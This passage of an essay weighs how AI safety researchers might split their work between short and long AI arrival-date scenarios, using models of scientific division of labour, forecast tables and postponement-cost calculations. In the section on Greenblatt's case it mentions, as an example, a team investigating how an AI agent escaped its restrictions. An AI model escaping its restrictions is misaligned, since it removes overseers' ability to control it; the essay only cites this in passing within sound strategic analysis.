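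Over 10,000 runs for each arrangement, the rings reached the truth more often than the fully connected groups, but the connected groups that got it right did so about five times faster. A few misleading early results can lead a whole connected group to drop the correct hypothesis before anyone has tested it properly. In a ring, those results spread slowly, so somebody is likely to keep testing it.

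There are several reasons to be careful with this result. As Weisberg points out, the hypotheses and the connections stay fixed throughout, and the scientists differ only in whom they hear from. Real researchers also differ in their methods, their stubbornness and their starting assumptions, and any of these might preserve diversity without limits on communication. A field that may have less than three years also can't easily accept a process that takes five times as long.

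The comparison with arrival dates is also imperfect. The field will keep getting evidence about when AI will arrive even if everyone prepares for the same range of dates, but it can lose evidence about leverage. If the first doctoral program on long-date problems disappoints and everyone hears about it, funders may never pay for a second, and nobody will learn whether the first was unlucky. Researchers should therefore share forecasts freely but be slower to give up on a kind of work after one or two failures.

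### Nobody wins a prize for being ready

Kitcher's prize works because chemists can tell who found the right structure. No such prize rewards people for having prepared for the right arrival date. If AI arrives in 2028 and nothing terrible happens, it will be hard to know whether the people who prepared for 2028 prevented a disaster or whether none was coming. If there is a disaster, there may be nobody left to give them credit. A researcher who prepares for 2045 would have to wait 19 years for recognition even if everything went well.

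AI safety researchers do compete for credit, but that credit depends on what colleagues think of their work now. Strevens's later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), examines how the priority rule can go wrong. According to Viola's summary in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015), Strevens argues that scientists often have to judge each other's projects long before any objective success. Colleagues may underrate an unpopular project, and funders may end it before it can succeed, so more people join mainstream projects than would be best. Arrival dates are an extreme case because the objective test may never come.

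Credit also depends on researchers' connections. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, give the example of the economist Thomas Schelling's simple checkerboard model of how neighborhoods become segregated. James Sakoda had developed a more general model in a dissertation 20 years earlier and published it in the same journal, one issue before Schelling. Schelling later wrote a book for a wider audience, and the model is now named after him. Rubin and Schneider argue that when credit accumulates in this way around well-connected people, the priority rule can push scientists away from the best division of labor. Someone who works almost alone on an unpopular date has few colleagues to tell others about their work.

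Employers and funders have a more direct influence. Kitcher imagined a ruler to define the best split, then left individual scientists to find it. Viola objects that many scientists can't choose a method unless somebody pays for it. When the European Commission backed the Human Brain Project, a huge attempt to simulate a brain on computers, almost 800 scientists signed an open letter in 2014 asking the Commission to reconsider. Many of them preferred other methods of studying the brain, but the Commission's decision could determine which methods got money.

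Coefficient Giving has more than half of the money in AI safety, which gives it more power over how researchers are divided than anyone has in Kitcher's community of chemists. If it pays for 46 jobs on short dates, it can probably fill them even if most applicants think long dates are likelier. If it pays for none, a researcher who notices the gap will struggle to work on short dates full-time. This power could correct some of the failures above, but it also makes the spread of researchers depend heavily on one funder's judgment.

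Kitcher's chemists can also switch methods without retraining. Viola points out that real scientists may need weeks to several months of it, so it is easier to create variety when a field trains and hires people than to move them afterwards. Early hiring choices can have lasting effects, because people who have settled on one approach tend to hire others who share it. A laboratory whose senior staff all expect AI in 2028 may come to have junior staff who expect the same. A few doctoral programs with different assumptions would protect well against this, but only if AI is still many years away.

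### Working on the date you expect

Disagreement might spread researchers out without any prize or ruler. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whom Viola quotes, observed that scientists often differ about which method is most likely to work. Even if each follows only their own best guess, they may end up trying many methods. In AI safety, researchers who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive would each do work suited to the date they expect.

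This has real attractions. Nobody needs to know what anyone else is doing, and nobody has to spend years on a scenario they doubt.

But the spread it produces depends on how much people disagree, which has little to do with how much effort each date deserves. Suppose 100 people give short dates a 40 percent chance on average, this average is correct, and leverage is the same for both dates. Their forecasts follow a bell curve around the average, and anyone who puts more than 50 percent on short dates works on them.

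| Typical distance of a forecast from the average | Short / long | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 2 / 98 | 40 |
| 10 percentage points | 16 / 84 | 85 |
| 20 percentage points | 31 / 69 | 98 |

The first column is the standard deviation. Sorting by belief works almost perfectly when people disagree widely, but very badly when they mostly agree. Researchers in the same field may well come to agree, because they read the same analyses and talk to the same friends.

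Sorting also exaggerates the effect of news. In the middle row, if a new report made everyone 20 points more confident in short dates, the number of people who should work on short dates would rise from 40 to 60, but the number who do would jump from 16 to 84. After the forecasts of November 2026, a field that sorted itself this way could abandon long dates very quickly, and it might have to return to them after the next report.

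With three ranges of dates, a whole range can go uncovered. Suppose half the field holds beliefs close to Ord's from early 2026, with 15 percent on short dates, 30 on medium and 55 on long, while the other half has 60, 25 and 15. If everyone works on the range they think most likely, the first half works on long dates and the second on short ones. Work suited to medium dates, such as middle-power policy, would have no staff because it is everyone's second choice, even though the field as a whole gives medium dates more than a one in four chance.

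The people who could correct this may not be in the field. Someone who doesn't expect transformative AI before 2060 has less reason to make a career in AI safety, so people in the field probably expect earlier dates than equally informed outsiders do. If they choose their work based on when they expect transformative AI, fewer of them will prepare for later dates than the full range of expert opinion would justify.

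A small change to the rule fixes much of this problem. Each researcher can compare their own probability for short dates with the share of the field already working on them, instead of asking whether short dates are more likely than long ones. They then work on short dates if their probability is higher than that share, and on long dates otherwise. In the two-date model with equal leverage, this means working where one more person would add the most, according to their own forecast.

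If the 100 people follow this rule and respond one at a time, between 41 and 43 of them end up on short dates in all three rows of the table, close to the best number, 40. In the middle row, a report that makes everyone 20 points more confident moves about 16 people under this rule, compared with 68 under simple sorting. The rule can't correct an error that everyone shares, and people will still overshoot if they all apply it at once.

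To spread out this way, researchers need some idea of how the field is already divided across dates. Nobody has measured this, but a rough estimate is often enough. Someone who believes roughly two-thirds of the field is planning for transformative AI to arrive soon should join that group only if they see a more than two-in-three chance of it arriving that soon.

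## Could nearly everyone work on short dates first and switch later?

Dividing researchers between short and long dates makes sense only if some of them should start preparing for long dates now. But work that would help if transformative AI arrives in 2028 has to happen now, while work for a 2045 arrival can apparently wait. Perhaps nearly everyone should prepare for short dates first and turn to later ones only if AI has not arrived by then.

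### Greenblatt's case

Ryan Greenblatt argues for roughly this in a reply to *Broad Timelines*. He accepts that forecasts should be wide, but thinks most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should focus on short dates.

Part of Greenblatt's case is that work on early arrival has more leverage. Few people are preparing for it, and the work is easier to aim because less will have changed by then. He also thinks that early arrival is riskier and that most safety work achieves more in a riskier world. People may also think more practically about a situation they can picture. He considers early arrival likely, with about a 25 percent chance of full automation of AI research by September 2028 and 50 percent by March 2031. Deferring to other experts would widen this forecast a little, but he doubts that it matters much.

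Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short dates to keep much of its value if transformative AI arrives later, and work aimed at later dates to keep less of its value if AI arrives sooner. For example, a team that investigates how one AI agent escaped its restrictions can use the same methods on the next agent, while a study of how to govern AI in 2045 helps little if transformative AI arrives in 2028.

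Delaney adds that plans are easier to lengthen than to shorten. Someone who prepares for 2028 and finds transformative AI still distant has time to make a new plan, but someone two years into a six-year plan who learns that it is a year away can't finish in time.

Several of these points are open to dispute. Forethought's note on leverage questions whether short dates offer more leverage. Greenblatt's claim about transfer is an impression from practice, and nobody appears to have measured it. The claim also fits research better than training. Levin points out that researchers preparing for a distant date have to guess what AI will look like by then, while a master's degree is useful at almost any date after graduation.

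Work on short dates can even do harm if AI arrives late. One reader replied to Greenblatt that Anthropic and other companies had used the belief that AI is coming soon to justify advancing the technology themselves, which did harm if AI would otherwise have come late. Greenblatt thinks such harms are usually small, but agrees that people working on short dates should watch for them. He is most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the field should work on improving the future beyond preventing an AI takeover, and that such work may have more leverage if AI arrives late.

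The main objection to working on short dates first is that some work, such as building a community, can't wait because it takes years of steps that must happen in order. How much would be lost by delaying it?

### The price of two years

Suppose a project needs T years and its founder postpones it by D years. If AI arrives before T, the project would have been too late anyway. If AI arrives after T + D, the project is ready despite the delay. Postponement loses the project only if AI arrives in between:

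*cost of postponing = chance that AI arrives between T and T + D × value of the project*

Suppose a doctoral program needs six years to produce its first graduates and does 100 units of good if they graduate before AI arrives. Its founder could start now or spend two years on short-date work first. The delay matters only if AI arrives in 2033 or 2034.

If we extend Greenblatt's forecast by assigning 5 percentage points to each year after March 2031, and treat full automation of AI research as the arrival of AI, there is a 59 percent chance that AI arrives before 2033, a 10 percent chance that it arrives in 2033 or 2034, and a 31 percent chance that it arrives later. The program could be expected to do 41 units of good if it started now. Postponing it reduces that to 31, a loss of about a quarter.

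The founder gains two years of short-date work. If a year of that work does as much good when AI comes early as a year on the program does when AI comes late, the two years are worth a third of the program, or 33 units. I assume that a quarter of the work is done if AI arrives in 2027, three-quarters if it arrives in 2028 and all of it if it arrives in 2029, and that the work has no value if AI arrives later. On Greenblatt's forecast, the expected gain is then just under 8 units. The founder should start the program now, unless short-date work has at least 1.3 times the leverage of work on the program.

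Compounding adds a second cost. If the program grows by 10 percent a year, a program that starts two years late is 17 percent smaller whenever AI arrives, even if it arrives long after the first graduation:

*added cost = chance that AI arrives after T + D × value of the project × share of growth lost*

On Greenblatt's forecast, this adds 5 units to the loss from postponing, for a total of 15, so short-date work needs twice the leverage to justify postponing. The table repeats the calculation for Ord's forecast from early 2026 and the AI Futures Project's from November, read as even odds of arrival by the end of 2027, with the chance that it still hasn't arrived halving every four years after that.

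| Forecast | AI before 2033 | In 2033 or 2034 | Later | Leverage needed, program of fixed size | Leverage needed, program growing 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 27% | 8% | 65% | 2.5 | 6 |
| Greenblatt | 59% | 10% | 31% | 1.3 | 2 |
| AI Futures Project | 79% | 6% | 15% | 0.7 | 1 |

The simple loss from delay is similar under all three forecasts, because each gives a 6 to 10 percent chance that AI arrives in those two years. The forecasts differ much more in how long the program would have had to grow. They also differ in the value of short-date work, though less than one might expect. The November forecast makes early arrival far more likely than Greenblatt's does, but it also makes AI more likely to arrive before anyone has finished two years of work.

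If short-date work has three times the leverage, the multiplier Levin tried for decisions before 2029, Greenblatt is right to put it first in every case except that of a growing program under Ord's forecast. If leverage is the same at all dates, the growing program should come first under both Ord's forecast and Greenblatt's own. So people who accept Greenblatt's probabilities can still reject his advice if they doubt his view of leverage.

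Transfer matters most to people with late forecasts. If a tenth of the value of short-date work survives when AI arrives after 2029, the leverage that work needs to beat the growing program falls from 6 to about 3.2 on Ord's forecast. But a founder who starts the program now has two years free at the end, and could use them for whatever is urgent in 2033. Counting those years raises the leverage short-date work needs on Greenblatt's forecast from 2 to about 2.4.

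Growth also has limits. A program that will soon run out of supervisors reaches its full size whether it starts in 2027 or 2029, so the delay only makes a few classes smaller. A movement or a research field may take decades to reach its limit, so it loses more from the same delay. The growth rate is therefore the first thing worth estimating for someone with a late forecast, but it matters little to someone who accepts the November forecast.

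Postponing a project can do more harm than postponing a slower one. On Greenblatt's forecast, a three-year project that does the same 100 units of good would lose 16 units from a two-year delay, compared with 10 for the six-year program, because AI is more likely to arrive in 2030 or 2031 than in 2033 or 2034. Working on short dates first may therefore do more damage to medium-date work, such as helping a middle power write its AI law, than to the slowest projects.

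Levin works through a similar choice about training. A student could take a master's degree in 2027 and 2028 and then do 40 percent more good each year until 2036, or start a policy job immediately. If AI is sure to arrive at the end of 2033, the options tie, because five years of work at 1.4 times the normal impact equal seven years at the normal impact. Levin then uses shares of important decisions that Greenblatt endorsed, with 15 percent falling before 2029 and 45 percent from then until the end of 2036. On these shares, the degree wins narrowly, by 63 to 60 (45 × 1.4 against 15 + 45). After Levin adjusts for leverage, it loses by 60 to 87. Even a small adjustment reverses the result, because the degree loses if work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as later work.

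### The cost of changing direction

These calculations assume that people can change work immediately and that they return to the project they postponed. If the founder needs an extra year to find a university post and rebuild old contacts, the delay is three years instead of two. On Greenblatt's forecast, the leverage needed for the growing program then rises from 2 to about 2.8. A one in four chance that the founder never returns raises it by about as much, not counting the value of whatever the founder does instead.

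People who leave may not return. Levin is on a four-year leave from a master's program and probably won't go back. The founder's old position may also disappear, or a funder may lose interest. Coefficient Giving's staff also closed its open call for proposals as a result of its turn toward short dates. Public accounts of such moves in AI safety rarely include how much work the person or organization lost, so the best evidence comes from other sciences.

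*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) found that researchers' new work tends to have less impact the further it is from their earlier work. This holds across fields and career stages. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health and found that getting scientists to change topic even slightly takes substantial funding. The expense may still be worthwhile, because targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists.

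Switching may be hard even for newcomers, who might expect it to be easy because they have less to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programs in a new discipline face a penalty at admission, and that those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. The admission penalty shrinks by roughly three-quarters if one of the applicant's recommendations comes from someone who publishes in the new discipline. This last finding is only suggestive, but it fits a study of 2,094 particle physicists, *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023), in which those with more varied expertise and contacts changed topics more. People who work on short dates now and plan to move later should probably keep a collaborator who works on long dates.

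Staying on the same topics can have drawbacks too. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning after 2012. They scored how similar each researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. After 2012, researchers who scored 10 points higher published about 0.3 more papers a year at the two leading conferences, but those papers ranked about 2 percentile points lower in citations. Researchers who had been successful before the change adapted more slowly. The study can't prove that staying with old topics caused the lower impact, though the result held under several other methods.

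Switching from work on short dates to work on long dates may be a much smaller change than switching disciplines. A researcher who tests today's models for deception could later study deception in future systems using most of the same skills, but a lobbyist who becomes a doctoral supervisor would start almost from nothing. Greenblatt's advice is therefore safest for people whose later work would resemble what they do now. The founder of the doctoral program could follow it by supervising two or three students on urgent problems at the university that will later host the program.

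### Todd's scoring of the forecasts

Todd's scoring of forecasts in October gives researchers who have chosen long dates less reason to rely on the many experts who expect AI to arrive late. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of those problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

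Todd predicted faster progress than most, but still underestimated it. Todd expected AI to score 97 percent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in 2030, and it had reached 94 percent by September. On a difficult programming test, Todd predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, and AI scored 53 percent a year before that. This was partly because Todd was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and so predicted a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly.

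Anyone whose long bet relies on older surveys of researchers or superforecasters should therefore move their dates earlier. This makes the bet less valuable, but not worthless. Graduates of the six-year program have a 73 percent chance of being ready in time on Ord's forecast, 41 percent on Greenblatt's and 21 percent on the November one. Someone who moves from Ord's forecast to Greenblatt's should value the program 44 percent less, but they should still stay with it if their next best option is worth half of what the program was worth before.

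There are also reasons not to move too far. Todd mostly scored benchmarks and revenue, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Those effects are closer to Ord's bar for transformative AI than test scores are. For a time, progress was also slower than the fastest forecasts predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. They raised the estimate to about 75 percent using data up to July.

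People can also correct for the same error twice. Todd had adopted the faster trend by the end of 2025, and Todd's later forecasts were more accurate. A researcher who did the same has already accounted for most of what the scoring revealed, unlike one who still uses a forecast from 2024.

### Which news should change a plan?

News is a reason to switch only if it changes which option is better for someone. Suppose the founder of the growing program has 1.5 times the leverage on short dates. Under Greenblatt's forecast, the founder should start the program, because postponing it requires a leverage of 2. Under the November forecast, postponing requires only 1, so the founder should do short-date work first. A former White House official with a leverage of 4 should already be working on short dates under Greenblatt's forecast, and a mathematician with a leverage of 0.5 should start the program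 under any of the three forecasts, so the November news gives neither a reason to change plans.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, draws a much broader conclusion from that news. Jurkovic thinks that superintelligence may well arrive by early 2028 and that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans that won't produce results soon enough. In Jurkovic's view, they should instead try to get AI companies, California or the federal government to slow or pause development within six to twelve months. Jurkovic thinks federal lobbyists should wait for a triggering incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

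The evidence behind this call is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The economist Karthik Tadepalli writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that he at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later thought people had concluded too much from them. Faster AI research at one company doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts in everything else, since progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

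The speed of the change is another reason for caution. Less than three months before their dates moved so sharply, the AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they felt somewhat more confident. Mowshowitz thinks the dates moved in the right direction, but that some people are overreacting and others are only catching up with what AI companies had been saying for months. Clear signals may become rarer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

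It helps to decide in advance what evidence would justify a switch. A similar speedup at a second company would be a good reason to move toward short dates, especially if outside assessors could rule out extra computing power as the cause. Rapid progress in the kinds of work where Tadepalli expects data to be a bottleneck would be another. One more record on a mathematics benchmark would add little evidence, because all the forecasts of nearer dates already assume that such records will keep being broken.

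People also need a signal for moving back. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that if things feel basically the same in 2028 as they did in mid-2025, the community should stop and reconsider its focus on doom, but could not define this trigger precisely. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues provides a more precise one. If 2027 ends without either a superhuman AI researcher or a deliberate slowdown, people who switched because of that forecast should reconsider long-date work.

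A slowdown would also be a signal. If Jurkovic's campaign succeeds, AI will arrive later, and the field will need the people and institutions that long-date work produces. *Against SURA* (Scott Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a global pause, ideally lasting decades, during which researchers would work on alignment or on making people more intelligent. If everyone leaves long-date work to campaign for a pause, few people will be ready to use the pause.

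### If everyone switches at once

Greenblatt's advice is for most people, and it can't hold for everyone, because the case for switching weakens as other people switch. Suppose the field in the two-date model has 40 people on short dates and 60 on long ones, and 30 of the 60 switch. Each person left on long dates then adds twice as much as before, and each person on short dates adds 43 percent less. If a founder needed a leverage of 1 to justify leaving long-date work before the others switched, they would need 3.5 afterwards.

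Medical research switched suddenly to COVID-19 in 2020. Scientists developed vaccines in record time, but *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* reports that articles on other subjects declined in top clinical journals as those on COVID-19 increased. By July 2020, about 1,200 clinical trials were suspended because of the pandemic. Some stopped because hospitals were closed to researchers, so the figure overstates how much work scientists chose to abandon. Medicine was also responding to an obvious emergency, while AI safety would be switching in response to a forecast.

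People in a field can also forget the work it has left behind. Alexander describes how AI safety shifted after 2023 toward working for a global pause and away from helping careful companies manage a race. Alexander thinks the change was right at first but went too far, and that newer members don't know anyone had seriously considered the earlier plan. This example is about plans rather than dates, but knowledge of long-date work could be lost in the same way if everyone doing it leaves in the same year.

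Organizations can limit the damage by moving in stages and saying publicly who is leaving which work. A research group of ten might move four people to short-date projects in January and decide about the rest in summer, when it would know how many other groups had moved. The founder of a doctoral program who leaves for two years could hand it to one supervisor with two students. A program that small wouldn't do much good by itself, but it would keep the university's approval and the reading lists, and the founder could return to it in 2029.
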